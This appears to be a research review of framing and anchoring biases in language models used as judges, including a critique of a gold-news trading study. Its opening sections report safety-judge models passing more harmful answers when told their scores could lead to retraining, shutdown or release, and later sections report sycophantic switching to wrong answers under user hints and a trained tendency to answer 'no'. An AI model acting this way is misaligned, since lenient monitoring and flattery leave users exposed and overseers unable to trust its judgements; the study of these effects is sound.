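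Operators sometimes mention what will happen to whoever wrote the text. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three models judge 1,520 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, with and without a sentence about the consequences for the chatbot. In two versions, low scores would lead to retraining or to permanent shutdown. In another, high scores would lead to release to millions of users.

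The judges were more lenient when the prompt stated a consequence of their scores. On answers to HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the share judged unsafe fell in 30 of 36 comparisons. The largest drop was for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on borderline harmful answers. It judged 33.1 percent of them unsafe with no consequence stated and 23.3 percent when high scores would lead to release. The threat of retraining lowered the rate by 7.1 points, and the threat of shutdown lowered it by 2.3.

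The judges do not seem to have been sparing the chatbot, because shutdown should then have had a larger effect than retraining. They also do not seem to have been weighing the risk to users, because the prospect of wide release should then have made them stricter. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has given the models a general tendency to avoid conflict, which fits the direction of the shifts but does not explain their order. A keyword search found no mention of the consequences in DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning.

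Some of the leniency made the verdicts more accurate. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly judged 10.0 percent of plainly safe answers to be unsafe when the prompt gave no consequence, and 7.3 percent when it gave one. But it also caught fewer overtly harmful answers, 92.0 percent under the threat of shutdown compared with 96.0 percent without a consequence. For a safety check, missing a harmful answer is probably the more serious mistake.

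A description of the reader can also affect a verdict. In *Same Claim, Different Judgment*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) had 22 models judge whether financial claims were true, with and without a scenario. A scenario might involve a small private investor who tends to follow the crowd, or a company owner in a particular region. They measured how F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, changed when the scenario was added.

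Scenarios with private investors, crowd-following or Asian markets caused some of the largest shifts, mostly by making the models worse at recognising true claims. A claim's truth does not depend on who reads it, so these shifts are errors if the operator wants to know the truth. However, a model might be simulating how the investor would judge the claim. The sizes of the shifts are uncertain because only 23 of the 144 claims were true, so changing the verdict on one true claim alters the share recognised by more than four percentage points.

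### The question

In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judge models whether a text had a property and, separately, whether it lacked that property, without changing the text or its context. The four tasks were to judge whether an answer was truthful, a text was toxic, a sentence was grammatical, or a chatbot's response gave real help with a prohibited request.

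The toxicity questions were "is the following TEXT toxic?" and the same question with "non-toxic". An invented example is the comment "Only an idiot would drive into town on a Friday." A judge might answer yes to the first question because the comment insults people, and yes to the second because it is a mild complaint about traffic. Each answer is defensible on its own, but they contradict each other. A moderation system that removes toxic comments would delete this one under the first wording and keep it under the second.

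Inconsistency is the share of texts for which the judge gives the same answer to both questions:

$$\text{inconsistency} = p_{YY} + p_{NN}$$

Here $p_{YY}$ is the share with two yeses and $p_{NN}$ the share with two noes. A consistent judge says yes to exactly one question in each pair, so half of all its answers are yes. The tendency to say yes, which psychologists call acquiescence, is the distance from that half:

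$$\text{tendency to say yes} = \text{share of all answers that are yes} - \tfrac{1}{2} = \frac{p_{YY} - p_{NN}}{2}$$

Suppose a judge rates 100 comments and gives two yeses to 9 of them, two noes to 3, and consistent answers to the other 88. The judge's inconsistency is 12 percent, and its tendency to say yes is +3 percentage points.

The table gives the results for six of the 14 judges. All columns except the last show inconsistency in percent.

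| Judge | Truthfulness | Prohibited help | Toxicity | Grammar | Average | Tendency to say yes (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 6.10 | 6.67 | 3.20 | 6.80 | 5.69 | −0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 5.60 | 10.67 | 2.10 | 4.70 | 5.77 | −1.38 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.50 | 5.46 | 3.20 | 7.40 | 7.89 | +2.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 17.80 | 12.67 | 70.90 | 4.30 | 26.42 | −3.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 84.70 | 63.00 | 44.94 | 45.40 | 59.51 | −18.22 |
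| Llama 3.2 1B | 59.36 | 80.08 | 34.18 | 91.55 | 66.29 | +0.19 |

GPT-5-mini had the lowest average, 5.69 percent, and Llama 3.2 1B had the highest, 66.29 percent. Answering by coin flip would give 50 percent. Random variation explains little of GPT-5-mini's average, since its verdicts differed in only 0.8 percent of cases when Hwang and colleagues asked it the same question three times.

Every contradictory pair contains exactly one wrong answer, so a judge's error rate must be at least half its inconsistency rate. At least 2.8 percent of GPT-5-mini's answers were therefore wrong, and at least 33 percent of Llama 3.2 1B's. The true rates may be higher, because both answers in a consistent pair can be wrong.

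Larger models were usually more consistent, but Qwen 2.5 14B contradicted itself on 70.9 percent of the toxicity pairs, compared with 5.7 percent for the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. An operator therefore has to test the model on the task it will be used for.

A model's overall tendency to say yes or no can hide how often it contradicts itself. Llama 3.2 1B contradicted itself more than any other judge, but it had almost no overall tendency because the times it said yes to both opposite wordings of a question cancelled out the times it said no to both. Qwen 2.5 3B leaned heavily towards no, which accounts for many of its contradictions. The OpenAI models all leaned slightly towards no, and three of the four Llama models leaned towards yes by one to two and a half points.

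Some of these contradictions may be failures to understand negation rather than the framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman studied. That plausibly explains the small models' contradictions, but not all of GPT-5's. In one case, a chatbot had responded to a request for a video game glorifying violence against civilians. When asked whether the response gave concrete guidance, GPT-5 answered yes and cited its specific design elements. When asked whether the response avoided concrete guidance, GPT-5 also answered yes and called the description high-level and generic. It described the same response in two incompatible ways, each supporting the answer it gave.

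All these prompts asked the judge to think step by step and give a one-sentence reason before answering, so chain of thought did not prevent the contradictions. It may have reduced them, but Hwang and colleagues did not run the test without it.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models that answered without written reasoning. Each question suggested an answer. In one case, a person wanted to sue a national chain after its local shop had closed, but did not know which office to name in the claim. Experts had classified this as a courts question. The models answered versions such as "Is this a consumer question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?"

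The models answered 52 to 61 percent of individual yes-or-no questions correctly. None of them answered every version correctly for even one case, but that is a strict standard because each case had about 63 versions on average. A model that was right 95 percent of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in only about 4 percent of cases.

The multiple-choice results show the size of the effect more clearly. The models chose the right answer 55 to 62 percent of the time with neutral wording, 70 to 90 percent when the wording favoured the right answer, and 48 to 62 percent when it favoured a wrong one. Some versions also drew attention to a particular fact in the case, so the question's wording was not always the only change. Kim and colleagues compared the two and found that a suggestive question lowered accuracy far more than a suggestive fact attached to a neutral question.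 Llama 3.1 8B, for example, was right 77 percent of the time when only the fact pointed to a wrong answer, and 34 percent when only the question did.

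## Do models inherit these biases from human text?

Training on human text seems to make models susceptible to framing and anchoring, but later training affects how strongly these biases appear and can add others that people don't have.

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a large body of text, so it tends to reproduce the most frequent patterns, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. If journalists mostly use "cuts" in gloomy articles and "keeps" in cheerful ones, a model will learn to predict gloomy text after "Miner cuts 8 percent of its staff" and may score the headline accordingly.

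The first evidence that models inherit these biases was that their errors resembled people's. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) recounts that in 2022, Binz and Schulz gave OpenAI's GPT-3 classic psychology problems and found several human-like errors, including a framing effect. But a model can match people because its training text described the experiment. And when *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested models on classic reasoning tasks in 2024, most of their wrong answers were not the ones people typically give. Even GPT-3.5, which showed human-like biases most often, did so in only 21.7 percent of its responses.

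Experiments that change one stage of training and keep the rest fixed give stronger evidence. Human biases could enter at three stages:

- **Pretraining** teaches the model to predict words in web pages, books and other text. The result is a base model.
- **Instruction tuning** trains the base model on example requests and good responses, many of which people wrote. It is a form of finetuning, which means further training of an existing model.
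- **Preference training** uses comparisons between responses, often made by people, to make the preferred kind more likely.

The third stage can produce a bias that no individual rater has. Raters who prefer the cautious answer in each case may end up with a model that answers "no" however the question is worded.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared base models with their tuned versions. One of their tests measured the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to favour a sure outcome over a risky one with a higher average payoff. In the control version, the model chose between a 20 percent chance of $4,000 and a 25 percent chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, it chose between an 80 percent chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The bias score is

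$$\text{bias} = \text{share choosing the target in treatment} - \text{share choosing it in control}$$

where the target is the $3,000 option.

The GPT-3 base model scored 0.00, an instruction-tuned version scored 0.24, and a version that also had preference training scored 0.67. Instruction tuning raised the score of the open model Mistral 7B from 0.03 to 0.29. Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is, also rose in all three model families tested.

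These results suggest that tuning causes the bias, but a model that chose at random would also score zero, because it would pick the $3,000 option equally often in both versions. The base models may therefore have been too poor at the task to show a bias they already had.

### Exchanging the finetuning data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) later tried to separate the effects of pretraining and finetuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They finetuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on two instruction datasets: Tulu-2, which consists largely of conversations, and Flan, which contains more than 1,000 language tasks. They ran each combination three times, changing only the random seed, which affects details such as the order of the examples. They then measured 32 biases, 30 of them with the tests that Malberg and colleagues developed.

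If the biases come mainly from instruction data, they should be similar in models tuned on the same dataset, whereas if they come mainly from pretraining, they should be similar in models with the same base. The table gives framing scores from −1 to 1, where a positive score means the bias is in the same direction as in humans. The last column shows the original versions, with OLMo fully finetuned on Tulu-2 and T5 fully finetuned on Flan.

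| Base model | Tuned on Tulu-2 | Tuned on Flan | Original tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| T5-11B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.44 |

Exchanging the datasets barely changed the averages. Individual runs varied a good deal, but all six T5 runs scored below all six OLMo runs.

T5 has the higher score in the original versions, which complicates this result. Itzhak and colleagues used a form of finetuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Fuller finetuning may change a model's framing effect more than theirs did.

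Across all 32 biases, models with the same base were still more alike. Models with different bases were on average about 12 percent further apart than models with the same base. Models tuned on different instruction datasets were about 4 percent further apart than models tuned on the same one. Itzhak and colleagues found the same pattern in six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral, this time with full finetuning.

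The choice of base model mattered more than the choice between two instruction datasets. This does not establish that biases come from pretraining, because exchanging the datasets cannot reveal a bias that both add, and the experiment did not test preference training. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as pretraining text, so the experiment cannot show that the text caused the difference in framing scores. Exposure to human text cannot by itself determine the size of the effect, since both models learned from large amounts of human writing, yet one had about four times the framing score of the other after the same tuning.

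Training the same architecture from scratch on different texts would be a better test, but Itzhak and colleagues considered it too costly.

Reward models, which developers train on human preferences to give each response a numerical score, can also inherit biases from their base model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten of them in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a reward model built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". One built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found matching differences in the word probabilities of the underlying pretrained models. These biases are preferences between values rather than framing effects.

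### What later training adds

Later training can also bring out a tendency the base model already has. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, added misleading hints to multiple-choice questions, such as "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong. Such a hint works much like an anchor. They counted how often a model that answered correctly without the hint switched to the wrong answer with it.

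Base models often abandoned right answers after a misleading hint when they read the questions as plain text. In chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, most of them rarely answered correctly even without a hint, so they had few right answers to abandon. After finetuning on about 200 ordinary assistant responses, a Llama 3.1 base model switched answers in chat format at least as often as a version tuned on 939,000 examples. None of the 200 examples contained a misleading hint, so the model could not have learned to switch by imitating them. Gupta, Zhang and Jin also traced much of the effect to a few components that the base model already had.

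*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found instead that base models almost never follow such hints. In its comparison of training stages, the switching rate rose from 5.3 to 57.7 percent after instruction tuning. Prompt format may explain part of the disagreement. When Gupta, Zhang and Jin used plain-text prompts to compare six base models with their tuned versions, tuning lowered the switching rate in four and raised it in one.

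The results for the last stage of training are harder to attribute to human influence. In this stage, reinforcement learning rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems, rather than answers that people like. The influence of misleading hints still grew in 12 of 13 comparisons.

Preference training can also introduce a bias, depending on what the comparisons reward. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tracked a bias towards harmless options through the training of two related models. In OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, the bias stayed flat through instruction tuning and rose sharply during preference training, which used comparisons between chat responses. OLMo 3 32B Think, whose preference data compared strong and weak answers to reasoning tasks, went through the same stages without developing the bias.

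In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied how much a model's favourite answers depend on the wording of the request. They asked models to make 4,442 arbitrary choices, each posed first directly and then in 30 everyday scenarios. One model answered 42 in 73 percent of runs when asked directly for a random number, but in only 13 percent when the request was a scenario, such as choosing a number for a raffle ticket.

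They then followed OLMo-3-7B through its training. After pretraining, the model had a favourite that persisted across scenarios on 9.8 percent of the questions, and this share rose only to 12.6 percent by the end of training. The share of questions with a favourite that disappeared when the wording changed rose from 8.0 to 38.9 percent. Some of that increase may come from less random answers rather than greater sensitivity to wording, because a base model whose answers vary widely has no favourite for a change of wording to remove.

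Finetuning can also create a framing effect on purpose, without any human judgements to copy. De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, trained models to decide whether factual claims were true. Each claim came in several versions, for example with emotional wording or an appeal to consensus. To make a model susceptible to one frame, they reduced the training penalty for accepting false claims in that frame:

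$$w_i = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if claim } i \text{ is false and uses the chosen frame} \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

With suitable settings, the model's overall accuracy stayed about the same, but it accepted different false claims. An ordinary dataset could accidentally have a similar effect if it corrected errors less thoroughly in sensational claims than in plain ones.

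Training can also reduce framing effects. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* describes a study of eight biases in which two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, were less affected by framing than other models but showed no comparable improvement on the other biases.

### Biases larger than the human ones

Models sometimes show larger biases than people do, which we would not expect if they copied human judgement exactly. *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) describes a medical study in which models often showed stronger biases than practising doctors.

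That is consistent with inheritance, because a model that favours the most common answer will exaggerate a human tendency. In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, the wording changed the share of people who chose the certain option by 50 percentage points. A model that learned only from human answers, but always gave the majority answer, would go from always choosing that option to never choosing it, a change of 100 points.

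A bias that people lack is a more serious problem for the claim that models inherit these biases from human text. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, gave the same dilemmas to models and people. The models exaggerated one human bias and showed another that people did not.

The exaggerated bias was a preference for inaction. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that in questions about helping others, people chose the altruistic option about half the time whether or not it required them to act. The four models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it meant changing nothing.

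The new bias was a tendency to answer "no". The researchers asked about an action and then about its opposite, such as leaving a meeting to help a roommate and staying in it. According to 404 Media, the wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the four models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of the biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version with chatbot training, and Centaur, which was finetuned on data from psychology experiments (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). Only the chatbot version showed the two biases strongly. Centaur is the most informative case because it learned directly from the choices of human participants and still did not acquire the biases.

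Cheung and colleagues concluded that chatbot training was the likely cause. People may still have contributed, because developers train chatbots to behave in ways that they and their users consider good. But preferring cautious answers from a chatbot is different from tending to say no in one's own life. The comparison also covers only one model family, and the base model may have appeared unbiased because it handled the questions badly. Differences between model families add to the doubt that the biases have a common human source. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, OpenAI's judge models leaned towards "no" and most Llama models towards "yes".

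This conclusion is compatible with the 2025 experiment by Itzhak and colleagues. They compared the effects of two instruction datasets, while Cheung and colleagues compared a model with and without chatbot training. A bias that chatbot training adds to every model would appear only in Cheung and colleagues' comparison.

### Preferences and beliefs

Whether a more capable model is less biased seems to depend on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models sixteen questions from classic human experiments, 100 times each. The models were GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama versions from 2023 and 2024. Six questions were about preferences, meaning which outcome the model would choose. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how probable an event is, and included a test of anchoring.

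One preference question tests for framing effects. In the first scenario, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000 or nothing. In the second, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. The safe option leaves $1,500 in both scenarios, and the gamble leaves either $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the safe option in the first scenario and gamble in the second. Bini and colleagues classed that pattern as human-like and choosing the safe option both times as rational.

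The table shows how many questions of each kind drew mostly human-like or mostly rational answers from the largest model in each family.

| Model | Preference questions, mostly human-like (of 6) | Belief questions, mostly rational (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

Newer and larger models had more human-like preferences and more accurate beliefs than older and smaller ones. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and Claude 3 Opus to four. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten.

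The model families also differed when Bini and colleagues analyzed all their models together. Gemini models were 22.9 percentage points less likely than GPT models to answer preference questions rationally. Llama models were 25 points less likely than GPT models to answer belief questions rationally.

Bini and colleagues conjecture that preference training may make advanced models' choices more human-like, while more data and computing power may help them answer questions about probability correctly. The first conjecture fits the GPT-3 results from 2023, in which the certainty effect was much stronger in the version with preference training. But neither study isolated the effect of preference training, and GPT-3 showed a framing effect before it had any.

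Larger models may also have memorized more about these famous experiments, which could produce both patterns. Textbooks give the correct answer to a probability puzzle, but for a choice between gambles they mainly report what most people chose.

In another experiment, models saw a chart of past values and predicted the next ones instead of solving textbook puzzles. The small models expected trends to last longer than they did, as people do. The large models' short-term forecasts were close to rational, but when forecasting five steps ahead, these models also expected trends to last too long.

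### An attempt to correct the biases

Bini and colleagues then tried to reduce the biases by adding instructions before the questions. In one sentence, they asked the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility, the standard economic rule for weighing outcomes by their probability. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions, though the second result is weakly significant. Asking the model to act as an ordinary retail investor lowered the share on preference questions by 3.9 points.

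More detailed help did not work. On three questions about gambles, the researchers added a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, which brought no improvement. They also tried an advance warning, which summarized Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human errors and gave an instruction to avoid them. Rational answers then fell by about 29 points and human-like answers rose by about 20.

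Bini and colleagues suggest that the problem was too much information. But the summary also described in detail how people choose, and a model that continues familiar patterns may have followed that description rather than the instruction not to choose that way. A shorter warning would help with overload, but it could still make the bias worse if it described the biased answer.

### What this means for scores

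Scoring a text usually combines a belief with a preference. When a judge model rates the severity of a fire from a headline, it estimates how much harm the fire did and then decides how bad that much harm is. The estimate has a right answer, but whether that much harm rates a 3 or a 4 out of 5 is a matter of preference.

If the pattern in Bini and colleagues' results carries over to scoring, a stronger model should make better estimates but may not become less sensitive to the headline's tone. That would fit Zhou and Zhang's headline test, in which the full article removed most of the bias, perhaps by improving the models' estimates. Some of the remaining bias may come from how the models value the outcome. But this is an inference from gambles and probability puzzles, and none of these studies separated the estimate from the valuation in a model's score.

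Better models should help more with tasks that depend mainly on beliefs about what is correct, such as checking a fact or a sentence's grammar. For other tasks, such as rating how misleading a headline is, the operator wants a human-like response, so a susceptibility to framing learned from human text may make the rating more accurate.

An operator who wants a second opinion should also check which base model each judge uses. Two judges built on the same base model may share its biases even if different companies tuned them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

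## Did asking a model to rethink its scores of gold news work?

The trading strategy that used rethought scores earned the highest return, but the experiment cannot show that rethinking was the reason. In *Can ChatGPT Overcome Behavioral Biases in the Financial Sector?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo score Chinese news about gold and then reconsider its scores. They reported that this method, Classify-and-Rethink, "effectively overcomes the framing effect". But they changed the trading rule along with the prompt, and they never had the model score the same story framed in two different ways.

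### The method and its results

Liu and colleagues compared three prompts for scoring articles from −1 (bad for the gold price) to 1 (good), in steps of 0.1. With the one-step prompt, the model scored the article directly. With the classify prompt, it first sorted the article into one of six categories, such as central bank policy or gold supply and demand, and then scored it. The rethink prompt added a step in which the model considered whether its score was reasonable given the long-term trend and revised it if necessary.

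The scores then determined whether a simulated investment was entirely in gold or entirely out of it. The simulation used closing prices on the Shanghai Gold Exchange from 2 January 2018 to 13 June 2023.

| Strategy | When it bought gold | Return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | At the start | 63.53% | 0.811 |
| One-step | Average of last 5 scores was low | 63.44% | 0.902 |
| Classify | Average of last 5 scores was low | 73.41% | 1.019 |
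| Rethink | Average of last 20 scores was high | 80.35% | 1.071 |

The Sharpe ratio measures return relative to risk:

$$\text{Sharpe ratio} = \frac{\text{average return} - \text{return on a safe asset}}{\text{standard deviation of returns}}$$

An investment that beats a safe deposit by 6 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has a ratio of 0.5. If its returns varied half as much, the ratio would be 1.

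The rethink strategy earned about 11.5 percent a year, compounded annually, and buy and hold earned about 9.5 percent. Five and a half years is a short period for measuring such a difference. If the ratios are annual, each has a standard error of roughly 0.4. Comparisons between the strategies are more precise because they all traded gold over the same period, but the gap of 0.05 between rethink and classify could still easily be chance, unless the two strategies held gold on almost exactly the same days.

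Results from one asset over one period often fail to carry over to others. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, tested language-model trading strategies on more than 100 stocks over two decades and saw most of the advantages reported in earlier studies fade. The FinMem system had a reported return of 61.8 percent on Tesla shares over six months. When Li and colleagues reran it for the same period with two other models, it returned 19.9 and 5.3 percent.

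### A different rule for the rethought scores

Liu and colleagues expected unreviewed scores to resemble the reactions of ordinary investors influenced by framing, so they bought gold when those scores were low. They expected reflection to remove that influence, so they reversed the rule and bought when the rethought scores were high. They also averaged 20 scores instead of five because the rethink prompt asked about the long term.

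An invented series shows how much the rule alone can matter. Suppose five gold stories appear each week and the threshold for buying or selling is zero. In the three weeks before the table begins, the weekly average scores were 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

| Week | Average of last 5 scores | Average of last 20 scores | Buy-low rule holds | Buy-high rule holds | Gold in the following week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
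| 1 | −0.2 | 0.20 | Gold | Gold | +1% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.20 | Cash | Gold | +3% |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.05 | Gold | Gold | +1% |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.20 | Gold | Cash | −2% |
| 5 | 0.2 | −0.10 | Cash | Cash | +1% |

The buy-low rule earns nothing over the five weeks and the buy-high rule earns 5.1 percent, though both use the same scores. With different price movements, the buy-low rule could have earned more than the buy-high rule.

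The reversal also changes what a high return means. Buying on high scores rewards accurate forecasts, but buying on low scores makes money when gold rises after bad scores, so it rewards wrong forecasts. The classify strategy beat the one-step strategy under the buy-low rule, which suggests that classification made the scores a better signal to bet against. That could still be useful to a trader, but it is poor evidence that the scores became more accurate.

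Liu and colleagues could have made the missing comparison without calling the model again, by applying the 20-score rule to the one-step and classified scores they already had. If the classified scores had returned about 80 percent under that rule, the second look would have added nothing.

Liu and colleagues also don't give the thresholds or explain how they chose them. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that choosing a setting by its performance in the test period makes the final result hard to interpret. They found that FinMem's developers had chosen its risk setting this way. Liu and colleagues may have fixed their thresholds in advance, but readers can't tell.

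### Rethinking without classification

Liu and colleagues also removed the classification step and had the model rethink its one-step scores. The return fell to 42 percent. Arranging the four returns by prompt makes the problem clearer:

| | Without rethinking | With rethinking |
|---|---|---|
| Without classification | 63.44% | 42% |
| With classification | 73.41% | 80.35% |

Rethinking was associated with a gain of 7 percentage points when the model had classified the news, and a loss of 21 points when it had not. If reflection reliably corrected framing, it should have helped in both cases. Liu and colleagues reasonably concluded that classification was crucial, but that conclusion weakens the case for reflection as a general remedy. They do not say which trading rule they used for the 42 percent result, so the rule may also explain part of the loss.

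Liu and colleagues also simulated random trading at the same frequency, which returned between 20 and 40 percent. The 42 percent result is barely above that range. The comparison is fair only if the random strategy held gold for as long as the strategy under test, and they say only that the number of trades matched. In a rising market, a random strategy's return depends mainly on how long it holds gold. Its expected return would be about 28 percent if it held gold on half of the days, and about 48 percent if it held gold on 80 percent of them.

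### Was there a framing effect to remove?

The study did not measure a framing effect, before or after rethinking, because the model scored each article only as published. The closest check compared scores from Chinese and English prompts, which typically differed by less than 0.1, but this changed the instructions and left the news unchanged.

Liu and colleagues also use the term more broadly than psychologists usually do. In one of their examples, people expect a fund that lost money last year to recover, yet they prefer a fund with five modestly good years to one with four very good years and a bad fifth. ChatGPT gave the same answers. These are different questions about different funds, and a person can consistently expect a recovery and still prefer steady returns. With news, Liu and colleagues worry that investors react to short-lived or sensational events and neglect the long term.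 That is a real problem, but it concerns which facts get attention as well as how the facts are worded.

In the rethink prompt, Liu and colleagues asked the model to review its score and also introduced the long-term trend as a new standard. A strike at a gold mine may raise the price this week and have no effect over five years, so the score could change from 0.6 to 0 without either score being biased. To find out whether the review mattered, they would have needed a version that used the long-term standard from the start.

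The paper's worked example does little to support the claim. A 2018 news item reported that gold had risen slightly after a steep fall in US shares, and also mentioned the investigation into Russian interference in US politics. The one-step score was −0.8, on the grounds that the investigation might reduce demand for gold. After classification, the score was 0.5, on the grounds that falling shares can send investors to safer assets. The rethink response then described 0.5 as possibly too optimistic, but raised the score to 0.7.

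The explanation also contradicts itself by listing stock market movements among the factors missing from the article, then citing the fall in shares as the reason for the higher score. The prompt asked for a long-term view, but the model described its result as a short-term forecast. The largest correction, from −0.8 to 0.5, came before any rethinking. Liu and colleagues nevertheless present the case as an example of rethinking helping the model avoid the framing effect. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) advises researchers to test such explanations rather than trust them for being fluent. One check it suggests is to give the model scrambled or irrelevant text and see whether it still produces a detailed story.

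Liu and colleagues also cite the distribution of the scores as evidence. One-step scores were mostly strongly negative, classified scores clustered at the two extremes, and rethought scores formed something close to a bell curve. They argue that a bell curve is more realistic. It may be, but a model can also produce one by moving doubtful scores towards the middle, even if that doesn't make them more accurate. The distribution also affects trading, because a prompt that lowers most scores can keep a buy-low strategy in gold for longer. That may be one reason the one-step strategy earned almost the same return as buy and hold.

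### Trading costs

The reported returns leave out trading costs. Liu and colleagues mention 30 sales of gold, which implies about 60 trades. With that many trades, a cost of about 0.17 percent per trade would erase the rethink strategy's advantage over buy and hold.

That is within the range researchers commonly assume. *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (Zhang, 2026) audited 91 papers on trading with language models and found that those deducting trading costs at a flat rate typically used 0.05 to 0.20 percent. At 0.05 percent per trade, the rethink strategy would have returned about 75 percent and kept most of its lead. At 0.20 percent, it would have returned about 60 percent and fallen behind. Of the 75 papers with a trading test, 51 percent left out costs.

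Four of the five researchers worked for E Fund Management, a Chinese fund company, and disclosed this as a potential conflict of interest.

### What the model may have remembered

OpenAI's *GPT-3.5 Turbo* page lists the model's knowledge cutoff as 1 September 2021. About two-thirds of the test period falls before that date, so look-ahead bias is possible.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a way to detect this problem. One of their examples is a headline from 28 July 2020, which reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after it received a loan to make drug ingredients. The shares rose sharply again the next day. A model that calls the headline good news may have understood it, or may remember the later rise. Gao and colleagues describe the mixture as

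$$\hat{\mu} = \mu(X) + \gamma L \varepsilon$$

where $\hat{\mu}$ is the model's forecast, $X$ is the headline and $\mu(X)$ is the forecast that the headline justifies. The surprise, $\varepsilon$, is the part of the later return that nobody could have predicted from the headline. $L$ is how much of the outcome the model has memorised, from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is how much of that memory enters the forecast. Look-ahead bias occurs when both $L$ and $\gamma$ are above zero.

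The first version of their test estimated $L$ from how familiar the prompt's text was to the model. In a 2026 revision, the model is given a company and a date, with no news, and answers "up", "down" or "unknown" to whether the share price went up or down that day. The estimate of $L$ is the total probability the model assigns to "up" and "down". For Kodak on 29 July 2020, the answer was "up".

Gao and colleagues then checked whether headline scores predicted returns better when $L$ was high:

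$$\text{next-day return} = a \cdot \text{score} + b \cdot L + c \cdot (\text{score} \times L) + \text{error}$$

The score is 1 for good news, 0 for neutral news and −1 for bad news. A positive $c$ indicates look-ahead bias. The test used 91,357 Bloomberg headlines from 2012 to 2023 and Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta with a stated cutoff of December 2023. A one-step improvement in the score predicted a next-day return 0.14 percentage points higher when $L$ was 0, and 0.30 points higher when $L$ was 1. An increase of one standard deviation in $L$ strengthened the signal by about 32 percent of its average size.

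A model can say "up" without remembering anything, so they also tested the recalled directions on their own. These predicted returns only in the half of cases where $L$ was higher. For 2024, after the cutoff, $L$ fell almost to zero and $c$ was no longer statistically significant. The loss of significance is weak evidence by itself because $L$ varied so little, but the fall in $L$ is what memorisation would produce. Headline scores still predicted returns in 2024, so the model's forecasts did not depend entirely on memory.

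An analyst could run the same test on gold by asking GPT-3.5, without an article, whether the price rose on a given date. The overlap affects every prompt in the study, so the important question is whether rethinking relies on memory more than scoring does. It might, because asking the model to consider the long-term trend could lead it to use what it knows about that trend. In Cao and colleagues' experiment, stating the purpose of a score similarly inflated returns before the cutoff.

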